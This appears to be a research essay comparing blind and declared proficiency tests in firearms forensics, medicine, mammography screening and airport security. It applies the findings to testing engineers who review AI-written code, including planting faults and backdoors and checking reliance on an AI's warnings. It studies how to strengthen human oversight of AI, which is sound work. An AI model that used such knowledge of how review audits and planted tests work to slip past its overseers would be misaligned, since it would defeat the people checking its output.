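| They know what to look for | Yes | The tester does not tell them |
| The cases are too easy | No | Harder cases |
| Problems are more common than in real work | Only if planted cases are rare | Many normal cases mixed in |

The easy cases matter most here because they are a common complaint about forensic tests, according to *Blind testing in firearms*, and because disguising them would not make them any harder.

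### Doctors on paper, under observation and undercover

Medical researchers have gone further than the laboratories in separating what people can do from what they normally do. They test doctors with vignettes, written or spoken cases for which the doctors explain what they would do. They also use standardised patients, actors who have learned symptoms and visit the doctors undercover. The difference between what doctors say they would do and what they actually do is called the know-do gap.

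Performance can differ greatly between open and covert tests. Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea and Pneumonia in Rural India*, studied 340 health practitioners in the state of Bihar, many of whom had no formal medical training. When given a vignette about a child with diarrhoea, 21% proposed a potentially harmful treatment, but 72% offered one when an undercover visitor described such a child.

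The two differ in more than secrecy. Someone who answers a vignette is taking an exam, while a practitioner with a worried parent in the room may feel obliged to hand over some medicine and may also earn money by selling it. The practitioner could do the same with a researcher watching, so the gap between 21% and 72% does not measure what secrecy adds.

*Money for Nothing* (Das and Hammer, 2007) describes a study in which doctors in Delhi answered vignettes and a researcher sat in on their consultations a month later. The doctors knew they were being observed and still did less than they had said they should in their answers. Private doctors, whose patients paid them per visit, came closer to doing what they knew than public doctors on a fixed salary. On average, less qualified private doctors even gave better care than better qualified public ones. Much of the gap between knowledge and practice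 therefore seems to be due to effort and incentives.

Being watched does have some effect. Leonard and Masatu (2006), in *Outpatient Process Quality Evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, interviewed patients of clinicians in the Arusha region of Tanzania about what had happened in their consultations. They included patients seen before the research team arrived, to learn what the clinicians did when unobserved. By the patients' accounts, quality was steady before the team arrived, rose by 13 percentage points when it did, and returned to about its earlier level between the tenth and fifteenth patient.

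If AI reviewers are anything like these clinicians, testers would not always need secrecy to see how they ordinarily work. A tester could announce the observation, let it run for a few days and discard the early results, since an engineer with two hundred changes to review cannot stay on best behaviour for very long. But the clinicians had no particular reason to think that the next patient had been planted to test them. A reviewer who knows that this week's work contains planted errors, and that somebody will count the misses, might well stay alert all week, because people probably get used to an observer but not to the fear of failing a test.

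*Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* (Peabody et al., 2004) found a difference in the other direction among 116 American doctors. They did 73% of what they should have done for undercover patients but only 68% on the vignettes, so the declared test slightly understated how good they were. Perhaps people leave out steps on paper that they would take without thinking when there is a patient in front of them. Any general rule that people do better on declared tests has to allow for quite a few exceptions.

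### A declared test that many examiners failed

In the declared firearms test of 2023, 22% of the examiners matched at least one of the four questioned bullets to the known gun, though it had fired none of them. Houston's examiners made no false matches when tested blind. Taken alone, these two results would suggest that declared tests make people look worse, contrary to the usual view.

That would be wrong too, because the bullets and the examiners were different. The three difficult bullets in the 2023 test all came from one gun similar to the known gun. The fourth came from a different type of gun, and 98% of the examiners eliminated it. The same examiners, on the same declared test, did badly on the other three. None of the paired studies found an effect of secrecy as large as this difference between bullets. In designing a test, choosing the right cases matters at least as much as concealing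 that they are tests.

The result also depends on how one counts the inconclusive answers. According to the table in Scurich and Albright, the examiners gave 840 answers on the three difficult bullets: 161 false matches, 272 correct eliminations and 407 inconclusives.

| How to score "inconclusive" | Wrong answers | Answers counted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As correct | 161 | 840 | 19% |
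| Leave it out | 161 | 433 | 37% |
| As wrong | 568 | 840 | 68% |

Scurich and Albright report a rate of up to 35% when inconclusive answers are excluded, slightly lower than their table implies. All three rates come from the same examiners looking at the same bullets.

The three percentages measure different things. The 19% is the chance that an examiner who received one of these bullets would wrongly link it to the gun. The 37% is the chance that an examiner who reached a conclusion got it wrong, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This is closer to what a jury needs, since juries mostly hear from examiners who have reached a conclusion. The 68% is the share of answers that did not rule out the gun, which is what its owner would care about, but it is a harsh way to score the examiners because some of the kits contained poorly marked bullets.

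If "inconclusive" counts as correct, an examiner could eliminate the easy bullet, answer "inconclusive" to the other three without looking at them, and get full marks. In most systems for overseeing AI, reviewers can similarly refer a doubtful output to someone more senior, which is often the right thing to do. But if a test never marks them down for this, the people who refer everything will get the best scores. If it always does, reviewers will learn to guess.

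Some examiners guessed. One had planned to answer "inconclusive" but believed the laboratory's rules no longer allowed it, so reported the definite answer that seemed closest. Others treated the absence of clear differences between two bullets as a match. An examiners' association collected these explanations and attributed the errors to the examiners' decisions, while Scurich and Albright put more of the blame on how the field designs its tests and trains its people.

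One proposal is to drop the inconclusive category and have examiners say how confident they are in each answer. With enough answers, a tester can measure how well an examiner tells matches from non-matches, separately from how cautious the examiner is. This would suit AI oversight, where two reviewers who are equally good at spotting faults may reject very different numbers of outputs only because one is more cautious.

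### When the answer key is other people's answers

Before seeing the test results, the testing firm had three laboratories try the bullets and, based on that trial, decided to accept both "elimination" and "inconclusive". This was still scoring by consensus, but among a small group of experts instead of the whole field. If those experts had all made the same mistake about the bullets, the answer key would have contained it.

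Clinical laboratories have the same problem with blood tests. According to the CDC report, proficiency testers generally compare a laboratory's result with those of other laboratories that use the same instrument and method, not with the true value. If an instrument reads everyone's cholesterol too high, the laboratories that use it will agree with each other and pass. Disguising the samples would not change this. The blood lead study is more convincing than most partly because it scored the declared and blind results against the same target ranges.

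Agreement between two examiners is also weaker evidence when the second knows the first one's conclusion. One of the examiners who made a false match in 2023 had a colleague verify it. The colleague knew the first examiner's conclusion and agreed without further discussion. Scurich and Albright cite a European study of real firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's answer. The correct answers in those cases were unknown, so the study cannot show who was right. It does suggest that a second reviewer who can see "approved" next to a code change will seldom object.

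Differences in the evidence explain only some of the disagreement between examiners. Two bullets from one gun can carry quite different marks, so the 2023 test was in effect a different test for each examiner. But in another experiment that Scurich and Albright describe, examiners compared almost exact plastic copies of the same cartridge cases, and their answers still varied considerably. Text and code are much better suited to such tests because every reviewer can get exactly the same faulty output. If some catch the error and others miss it, differences in the material can't be the reason.

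### Where the 46% comes from

Papers in favour of blind testing often say it can cut errors by as much as 46%. Hundl and colleagues attribute this figure to "recent analysis of proficiency testing", and *Blind testing in firearms* repeats it. The figure sounds like a drop in errors observed at crime laboratories after they introduced blind tests.

The 46% figure comes from a game that Cowan and Koppl (2011) paid people to play at a university's experimental laboratory, described in *An experimental study of blind proficiency tests in forensic science*. A "sender", representing the crime laboratory, made a report to a "receiver", representing the judge or jury. Some senders earned more for an inaccurate report than for an accurate one, which imitated bias. The experimenters imitated blind tests by auditing reports at random and fining senders for inaccurate ones. The senders' error rate fell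 by up to 46%, depending on the level of bias, and the receivers' errors fell by up to 26%.

The 46% reduction was measured, not just calculated from a model, but it was measured on players with money at stake. No one took part as a forensic analyst or examined any evidence. The reduction is also relative, so a fall in the error rate from 20% to about 11% would count as 46%.

The payoffs explain most of what happened. In one version, a sender gained 25 cents from an inaccurate report if nobody checked it and lost $5.25 if somebody did, and the chance of a check was 10%. On average, being inaccurate therefore changed the sender's earnings by

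0.1 × (−$5.25) + 0.9 × $0.25 = −$0.30

A sender who could do this calculation would report accurately. In another version, inaccurate reports still earned an average of 15 cents more than accurate ones, despite the audits. Cowan and Koppl found that the penalty reduces errors only if it is large compared with the payoff.

More generally, if the chance of a check is q and an unnoticed inaccurate report gains the sender g, the sender does better by being honest only when the loss from being caught is more than g × (1 − q)/q. That threshold is nine times the gain when one report in ten is checked, and nineteen times when one in twenty is checked, the rate Houston was aiming for in 2018.

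All this is about whether blind tests deter carelessness, which is a separate question from whether they measure accuracy better. A test could do either without the other. Parsons and colleagues also suggest that occasional blind samples may discourage laboratories from treating declared samples specially, but they did not test this.

Deterrence should work best on errors that people choose to make. An engineer who approves an AI's code without reading it saves perhaps ten minutes each time, and might stop if one change in twenty contained a planted fault and approving it had consequences. A fine would not help an engineer who reads every line but cannot see what is wrong, though it might well encourage them to reject more good code.

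## Known cancers slipped into breast screening

Radiologists who read screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays of women without symptoms, have much the same problem as the engineer with two hundred code changes. Only about three women in a thousand have cancer, and a radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out for years, if ever.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) tested radiologists at a large academic hospital on the same mammograms twice, first disguised as ordinary work and later in a session the radiologists knew was a test. They missed 30% of the cancers in the blind test and 12% in the open one. Supporters of blind testing would expect a gap like this, but secrecy was only one of several differences between the two tests.

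### Fifty cancers in nine months

Robyn Birdwell, the radiologist on the team, picked 50 mammograms of women with confirmed cancer and 50 of women who showed no sign of it for at least two years afterwards. Some of the cancer mammograms were from screenings one or two years before the diagnosis. A radiologist had passed them as normal at the time, but Birdwell could see the cancer in retrospect.

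The team gave each case a fictitious name, an identification number and a medical history, and added it to the hospital's screening queue. Radiologists there read mammograms in batches, hours or days after the X-ray, so nobody would wonder where the patient was. Each case went to whichever radiologist reached it first, and only that person read it.

Fourteen radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, and the hospital's ethics board had approved the study, but the radiologists did not know which cases were fake. When a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on a planted case, the team revealed that it was a test. A radiologist who passed a planted case as normal was not told. None of the 14 reported recognising a planted case, so the discovery rate was zero, although they were not offered gift cards for guessing.

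They did get reminders that the study was running. They flagged 35 of the planted cancers and 10 of the normal cases, or about three notices each over nine months. Evans and colleagues estimate that the planted cases raised the prevalence of cancer in the queue from about 0.3% to about 1%. That is still very low, but it means roughly 70% of the cancers in the queue were planted.

Nine months after the blind test ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, in about three hours.

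| | Blind test in the clinic | Declared test in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Readings of each case | 1 (by one of 14 people) | 6 |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms on normal cases | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference in false alarms might be due to chance. None of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic was impossible to see. All six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The pattern was the same when the team compared only the six people who took both tests.

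### Why people miss rare things

Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses to the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The effect shows up reliably in laboratory experiments. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a 2005 experiment in which volunteers searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

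People miss rare targets partly because they give up sooner. Eye tracking shows that they look at fewer places in an image when targets are rare. They also want stronger evidence before they say that a target is there. Someone who has pressed "absent" two hundred times may also press it again before noticing the target. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that letting people correct their answers removes these slips. In difficult searches, however, the prevalence effect remains even when people can correct their answers.

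Wanting more evidence for rare things is usually sensible, because an ambiguous sign of something rare probably has a more common cause. But it makes misses alone a poor measure of ability, since a radiologist can catch more cancers either by reading mammograms more accurately or by flagging more of them.

### Telling skill from caution

Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose that each mammogram gives the radiologist an impression of how suspicious it is, scored as a number. For cases without cancer, these numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For cancers, the distribution has the same shape but a higher mean, d′. The radiologist flags every case whose number is above a threshold.

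The distance d′, called sensitivity, measures how well the radiologist can tell cancers from normal cases. (Doctors instead use "sensitivity" for the share of cancers caught.) With a lower threshold, the radiologist catches more cancers and raises more false alarms, but d′ stays the same.

Both quantities can be worked out from the catch rate H and the false alarm rate F. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it, so that z(0.5) = 0. Then

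d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here c is the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two means. A positive c means the radiologist is inclined to say "normal", and a negative c means the opposite.

In the blind test, the radiologists caught 70% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 20% of the normal cases:

d′ = 0.524 − (−0.842) = 1.37

c = −½ × (0.524 − 0.842) = +0.16

In the declared test they caught 88% and raised false alarms on 27%:

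d′ = 1.175 − (−0.613) = 1.79

c = −½ × (1.175 − 0.613) = −0.28

So in the declared test the radiologists flagged cases more readily and also seemed better at telling cancers from normal cases. If only their threshold for flagging a case had changed, they would have missed 17% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 34% of the normal cases. The change in threshold therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the fall in misses.

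The other third, which comes from the difference in d′, may not be real. With 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, the 95% confidence interval for d′ in the blind test runs from about 0.8 to 1.9, which includes the declared value of 1.79. The two values of d′ differ by 0.42, with an interval from about −0.2 to 1.0, and the thresholds differ by 0.44, with an interval from about 0.1 to 0.7. These intervals treat all the readings as independent, but six people read the same films, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The radiologists almost certainly changed how readily they flagged a case, but it would take a test several times as large to show whether they also got better at telling cancers from normal cases.

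Other studies differ on this. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a paper on a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions, describes the prevalence effect as mostly but not entirely a shift in the threshold.

Was the threshold in the clinic wrong? A radiologist who only wanted to make as few errors as possible at 1% prevalence would pass almost everything as normal. If p is the prevalence, the best threshold satisfies

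e^(d′c) = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

With the clinic's figures, the left side is 1.24 and (1 − p)/p is 99, so the threshold was about right for someone who considers a missed cancer 80 times as bad as a false alarm. One can argue for a higher ratio, but this doesn't look like carelessness. The same calculation for the declared test gives a ratio of less than two. Presumably the radiologists' priorities didn't change that much, and they adjusted their threshold much less than the jump in prevalence called for.

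The blind test also provides very little information about any individual radiologist, because each read only three or four of the planted cancers. At the same pace, it would take more than ten years to give each of the 14 radiologists 50 such cases.

### What else changed between the two tests

Cancer was much more common in the declared session, but the radiologists also knew they were being tested, and they read a hundred cases in a laboratory with no patients to worry about. Any of these differences could have changed their error rates.

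Evans and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because people should try harder when the patient seems real. That is reasonable, but the clinical laboratories that tested blood for lead also had real patients and still did better on the declared samples. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, suggests that low prevalence causes perhaps half of the errors in screening. That estimate would follow from the gap between 30% and 12% only if prevalence caused nearly all of the gap.

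An experiment that changed only the prevalence of cancer would be hard to run. A declared test at 1% prevalence would need 5,000 mammograms to include 50 cancers, which would take each radiologist 150 hours at the pace of the laboratory session. If enough cancers were planted in the clinic to reach 50%, radiologists would quickly notice. Evans and colleagues suggest planting cases among women who have been called back for further examination, since cancer is already more common in that group.

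The cause matters for testing AI reviewers because a declared test can make errors as rare as they are in real work, but people will still know it is a test. The study shows only that a declared test can overstate how well people do their work when half its cases are bad, not that declared tests do so in general.

Some experiments have changed only what radiologists expect. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* (2011), Reed, Ryan and colleagues showed radiologists the same images more than once and gave them different figures for how many were abnormal. When the radiologists expected more abnormal images, they looked at each image for longer, but their accuracy did not measurably change. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists read 47 chest X-rays, and expecting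 more disease led them to report too much of it.

Changing the actual prevalence has had mixed effects. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, found only three such studies in medical imaging. In one, doctors caught 60% of blood clots in the lungs when a fifth of the scans contained a clot, and 75% when three fifths did. The other two came from one research group, which varied the prevalence of abnormal chest X-rays between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on accuracy. But its accuracy measure, like d′, doesn't depend on the threshold for calling an X-ray abnormal, so the radiologists may still have become more cautious.

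*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) reports a result in the opposite direction. Ten radiologists looked for three kinds of lesion, whose prevalence ranged from 2% to 40%, and missed the most common kind more often than the others.

### Radiologists who did worse in the laboratory

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists re-read mammograms that they had once read for real patients, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and had differed less from one another. If declared tests generally inflated radiologists' scores, the laboratory scores should have been higher.

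Boone and colleagues found two more comparisons of this kind, and in both, people performed better in the clinic. They suggest that people may take less care when no patient depends on the answer, and that researchers often hold study sessions at unsocial hours, after a day's work.

But the comparison favored the clinic in at least two of the three studies. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists in Gur's study had computer assistance only in the clinic, and that those in another study had extra images there. When Soh and colleagues gave ten Australian readers the same information in both places, the readers scored slightly higher on the test, though their catch rates and false alarm rates did not differ significantly.

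Even this slight gain may come from how the researchers chose the cases. Each reader's set was meant to contain ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed. That fixed the clinic catch rate at around 50%, however good the reader was. On a second try, someone who normally catches 70% of such cancers would on average catch about 14 of the 20 without being any more alert.

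Even a test with the right average score may be bad at showing which radiologists are good. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*, gave declared tests to 83 American radiologists and compared the results with their records in practice. The correlation between the share of cancers they caught on the test and the share they caught in practice was only 0.15, where 1 would mean both ranked the radiologists in the same order. It rose to 0.46 for tests with fewer cancers (15 of about 110 cases) that were also harder to see.

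Some of this weakness is due to the clinical records. The average radiologist in the main comparison had seen 26 cancers in three years. With so few cases, a radiologist whose true detection rate is 87% could, by luck alone, have a recorded rate anywhere from about 75% to 100%. No test could predict such a noisy record very well. Still, the pattern suggests that a declared test is more informative when the errors are rare and subtle, which an employer can arrange without deceiving anyone.

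### Adding fake cancers to keep people alert

People miss rare things partly because they are rare, so planting more cases could improve detection as well as test it. Airports already show baggage screeners pictures of fake weapons.

Chen and Howe hoped to do this for breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. They proposed having only one person read each image and use the time saved to read extra images with fake targets. After each fake, the reader learns whether they caught it. Chen and Howe tested this on volunteers, mostly students, who searched noisy backgrounds for a faint letter T or, in a second experiment, for a blurred disc that looked a little like a tumour. Real targets appeared in 4% of the images. Adding the fakes raised the share of images with a target to 44%, and the volunteers knew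 about the fakes.

With the letters, volunteers caught more targets and probably raised more false alarms, with only weak evidence that d′ had improved. With the discs, they again caught more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ stayed about the same. Chen and Howe had wanted to run a clinical trial next but concluded that they could not recommend one.

The fakes were compared with a second reader, which is a demanding test. The experiments suggest that fake targets help no more than a second reader does for the same amount of work, but they don't show how fakes would affect someone who reviews alone. Chen and Howe told the volunteers about the fakes because they thought it would be impossible to deceive professional radiologists. The 14 radiologists who consented in advance show that this is not quite true, though a programme that made 44% of cases abnormal would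 be impossible to hide.

Short bursts of targets have done somewhat better. In a simulated baggage search described by Chen and Howe, researchers interrupted a long run at 2% prevalence with blocks of 40 images, half with targets, and gave people feedback. Misses fell and false alarms rose, while d′ stayed about the same. Two later studies, of people who check cervical cells for cancer and of newly trained airport screeners, found that bursts improved d′ as well. The effect wears off after a few dozen cases, so the bursts would have to be frequent.

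False alarms are a serious drawback when real problems are rare. If the hospital's radiologists read every mammogram as they did in the declared session, they would find about 0.5 more cancers per 1,000 women than at their usual rates, assuming three of the women had cancer. They would also raise about 70 more false alarms, or around 130 for each additional cancer found. That many false alarms may be acceptable for finding a cancer, and might be for finding a backdoor in a power station's software, but would not be for finding an ordinary bug.

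### When software marks the suspicious places

Mammography has for many years had its own version of AI assistance, called computer-aided detection, which is software that marks possible cancers on an image for a person to check. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues had these marks on their images, so the blind test measured people working with the software.

In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) ran experiments in which untrained volunteers looked for rare cancers with the help of the software's marks. Correct marks improved detection, but the volunteers missed many more cancers when the software marked the wrong place or nothing at all. Kunar and colleagues attributed this to over-reliance, which is much the same as automation bias.

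Kunar later tested whether the timing of the marks matters. In each of two experiments, twenty students read 1,000 mammograms under each condition, 100 of which had a cancer pasted in. The software marked 60 of these correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 and left 20 unmarked. The students missed fewer cancers when they searched the image themselves before seeing the marks than when the marks were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. When they could choose whether to see the marks, they chose to see them only 34% of the time.

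The participants were students and the software was fairly simple, so the size of the effect may differ for professionals and current AI. But anyone testing a reviewer who works with an AI's warnings should plant some errors that the AI has not flagged. Otherwise, the reviewer could pass by following the warnings.

### Would radiologists accept it?

Evans and colleagues think hospitals could use planted cases as a routine audit, although preparing the cases for the study took a lot of work. According to Boone and colleagues, *The war on terror and radiological error?* (2010) had already proposed slipping abnormal test cases into radiologists' daily work.

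Radiologists seem fairly open to being tested with planted cases, at least in a survey of about 150 people reported in *Can radiologists learn from airport baggage screening*. More than half wanted to hear their result on a planted case immediately. While 97% thought the radiologist should get the result, only 57% thought the radiologist's supervisor should. About three quarters wanted the tests to include easy cases and only 53% wanted hard ones, which is a good reason for someone other than the radiologists being tested to choose the cases.

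## Test images and covert tests at airport checkpoints

Airports plant far more test cases than the hospital that slipped 100 mammograms into its queue. All day, software adds pictures of bombs, guns and knives to the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Occasionally, an undercover tester carries a real or dummy weapon through the checkpoint. Both test the same workforce, but the added pictures measure how well one person reads X-rays, while the undercover tests measure how well a whole checkpoint stops weapons.

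### A fictional weapon in a real bag

Airports call the software threat image projection. It usually adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of records from a European airport where the rate was 2.9%. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, one for each type of X-ray machine. Most of the images showed homemade bombs. Each weapon appeared from four angles, so a library held about 250 different weapons. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

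The software picks the weapon and its position in the bag at random. Tests take very little work to create, because any passenger's bag can become one and nobody has to forge paperwork. But nobody checks the resulting image. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Some airports instead use X-rays of whole bags with weapons already packed in them. Testers can then discard bad images, and can also show bags known to be harmless to count false alarms.

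A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns immediately whether the weapon was fictional. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or check it for traces of explosives. A screener who doesn't react to a fictional weapon in time gets a message about the miss (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

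The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) employs the screeners at most commercial airports. Its local directors check the scores every month and send anyone below a secret target for retraining, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's audit agency. TSA headquarters also uses the scores to maintain the image library. It may replace an image that nearly everyone catches, and it checks whether images that people often miss are unrealistically hard.

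However, GAO found that nearly 14% of airports reported no image scores in 2013. Some had older machines that could not send the data automatically, and nobody had sent it by hand. TSA had also switched off the test images on some new machines for an extended period because the software was incompatible.

### What an image score is worth

The usual score is the share of fictional weapons that a screener catches. It ignores false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would get a perfect score, although colleagues would soon notice the delays. For real bags, the system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded only the total number that screeners rejected, and many of those held nothing more dangerous than a large bottle of shampoo.

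Luck also affects the score, since some screeners get easier images than others. Researchers measure this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7 is enough to roughly divide screeners into better and worse, and required between 93 and 189 images per person, depending on the period. Decisions about an individual ideally need 0.9, which required between 357 and 728 images. The average screener saw 345 images in six months, or about 58 a month. If American screeners see them at a similar pace, TSA's monthly check sends some people for retraining because of bad luck.

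The number of images needed went up because scores rose. By the later periods screeners were catching around 90% of the fictional weapons, and it takes more images to tell people apart when nearly everyone does well. The screeners may have become better at their jobs, or they may have learned to recognise the weapons, since a screener who stayed for all four years would have seen each one about four or five times on average. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. An AI company that kept planting the same bugs would have the same problem interpreting its reviewers' rising scores.

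At the European airport, screeners who did better on the test images also tended to do better in covert tests. Buser and colleagues compared the two, using only covert tests in which the item was in a bag. Screeners caught 79% of the items in these 1,184 tests, which was less than they caught in the images, so a screener with an image score of 90% would not necessarily catch 90% of real weapons. A screener whose image score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a covert item, which would raise a catch rate of 79% to about 85%. Earlier evidence was mixed, with a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

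How well the tester hid the item made a bigger difference. The statistical model in the paper implies that an average screener at one of the checkpoints would catch 82% of guns in the easiest tests, 61% in the middle group and 35% in the hardest. Some of that gap may come from hindsight, though, because the airport's quality team reviewed the difficulty of each test after it knew the result, and a gun that somebody has just missed probably seems harder to spot.

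Airports also use fictional weapons to keep screeners alert, since people tend to miss things that rarely appear. The study cannot show whether this works, because it had no comparison group of screeners who never saw the images. The best evidence that practice targets improve attention still comes from the experiments that presented them in short bursts.

### What immediate feedback gives away

An airport has to tell screeners at once when they catch a test image of a weapon, because otherwise a colleague would search the bag for a weapon that isn't there. It doesn't have to tell them about a miss, but doing so while they can still remember the image probably helps them learn, and it's also meant to motivate them.

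The drawback is that screeners soon learn how often tests come. If one bag in 34 is a test, the chance of seeing 200 bags in a row without one is about 0.3%. A screener who got no messages for that long could safely conclude that the software was off, as it was for a while at some American airports. But as long as the software chooses at random, screeners who know the rate still can't predict which bag will be the next test, because the chance is 2.9% for every bag, even the one right after a test. If the software tested exactly every 34th bag, screeners could predict the tests, which would be useless within a day.

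Screeners also learn from feedback that the weapons they find are fake. Over four years, a typical screener at the European airport would detect more than a thousand fictional bombs and might never find a real one. The message "no test image" should alarm a screener who is sure they have seen a bomb, because it means the bomb may be real. In practice the message nearly always follows a false alarm, so screeners may come to read it as reassurance. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason to run covert tests too. As another protection, the airport requires staff to inspect the bag anyway.

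A company testing its code reviewers would need a similar rule. If an engineer flags a change as malicious and learns that it was not a test, somebody has to investigate it. The company should tell engineers immediately when they catch a planted fault, or they may waste an afternoon tracing its source. When an engineer approves a planted fault, the tester must withdraw the change before it ships, but can wait a few weeks before telling the engineer. With this delay, the engineers who miss the most faults would know the least about how often they are being tested, but they would also keep making the same mistake until they were told.

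### Undercover passengers

TSA's main programme for covertly testing screeners ran about 6,500 tests a year when GAO reviewed it. Local staff recruited people to carry knives, guns or dummy bombs through the checkpoint. By law, a screener who missed an item had to retrain before doing that screening task again. TSA headquarters also had red teams that tested the screening system as a whole, and the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, ran separate tests.

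The local tests were not always very covert. In 2015, TSA hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than when local staff ran it. TSA suspected that screeners had been recognising the local testers. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners didn't know, and one small airport turned to new recruits and people from the National Guard and the FBI. Because the airports and the type of test were the same, this is fairly good evidence that blind tests overstate performance when people know they are being tested. But the scores are secret, and TSA was still looking for other causes. The gap shrank after headquarters discussed the results with the local directors.

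Sometimes the leak came from TSA itself. A 2009 inspector general's report, covered by the trade publication Defense Daily, dealt with a message on a TSA network that described covert testers. The message revealed, among other things, that they travelled as a couple and that the woman's identity card showed someone of a different race. A senior official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general about it.

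The best-known results come from Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), who reported for ABC News in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, citing officials who had heard a briefing on the results. The official summary, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), withholds the number of tests and the results, but states that the purpose was to assess the body scanners, their software and the screeners.

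Officials confirmed that the results were bad but did not confirm the figure. John Roth, then the inspector general, called them "disappointing and troubling" in his Senate testimony (Roth 2015, *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*). His testers, who were auditors with no special training, found fault with the equipment, the procedures and the people. Neffenger (2015), testifying as the head of TSA, said the failure rate had "greatly disturbed" him. The agency may already have known about the problem, since its own covert tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

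The leaked account doesn't quite match the official one. ABC described red teams at dozens of airports, while Roth described auditors at eight. If the checkpoints did miss 67 out of 70 items, they caught only 4%. That rate is low even allowing for the small number of tests, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 12%.

Other rounds of testing also went badly. At a 2015 U.S. House hearing, a speaker recalled a 2007 leak that put the failure rate at 75%. After new tests in 2017, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) reported weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures and made eight recommendations, but again gave no figures. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reports that when ABC News asked a source whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." CBS News put it at over 70%,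 according to the Washington Free Beacon's *More than 70 Percent of TSA Screenings Missed Test Weapons, Bombs*. Nobody outside the government can tell whether these tests were as hard as those in 2015, so the apparent improvement may not be real. Covert tests of checked baggage also found weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022).

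Finding a weakness through a covert test does not guarantee that it gets fixed. Nine weaknesses found this way were still formally unresolved in September 2018, according to *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026). Jeffrey Price, an aviation professor Rahmanan interviewed, warns against judging today's checkpoints by old findings and wants more recent tests.

In November 2025, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general issued a classified report on new red-team tests. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, investigators questioned whether scanners could reliably find weapons in shoes, which passengers no longer have to take off. The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, and nearly five months later TSA had not sent its required response. An AI company would also have good reason to keep secret which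 planted faults its reviewers miss, but the people who run the review process have to know.

### Testing a reviewer and testing a review process

American checkpoints let almost everything through in the 2015 covert tests, but according to GAO the testers hid the guns and dummy explosives on their bodies, so the person at the X-ray machine had no chance of seeing them. A checkpoint whose X-ray operators had perfect scores on test images could have failed all 70 tests. TSA keeps its screeners' image scores secret, so it is unknown whether they were good. At the European airport, where the covert items were in bags, the results of the two kinds of test agreed much better.

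| | Test images | Undercover tests |
|---|---|---|
| What they test | One person's reading of X-rays | Scanners, procedures and everyone at the checkpoint |
| Number at the European airport in four years | 1.2 million | 1,184 (items in bags only) |
| Can they judge one person? | Yes, with enough images | Hardly (2.5 tests per screener) |
| Can they find a gap that nobody watches? | No | Yes |
| Main weakness | Familiar or unrealistic images | Recognisable testers |

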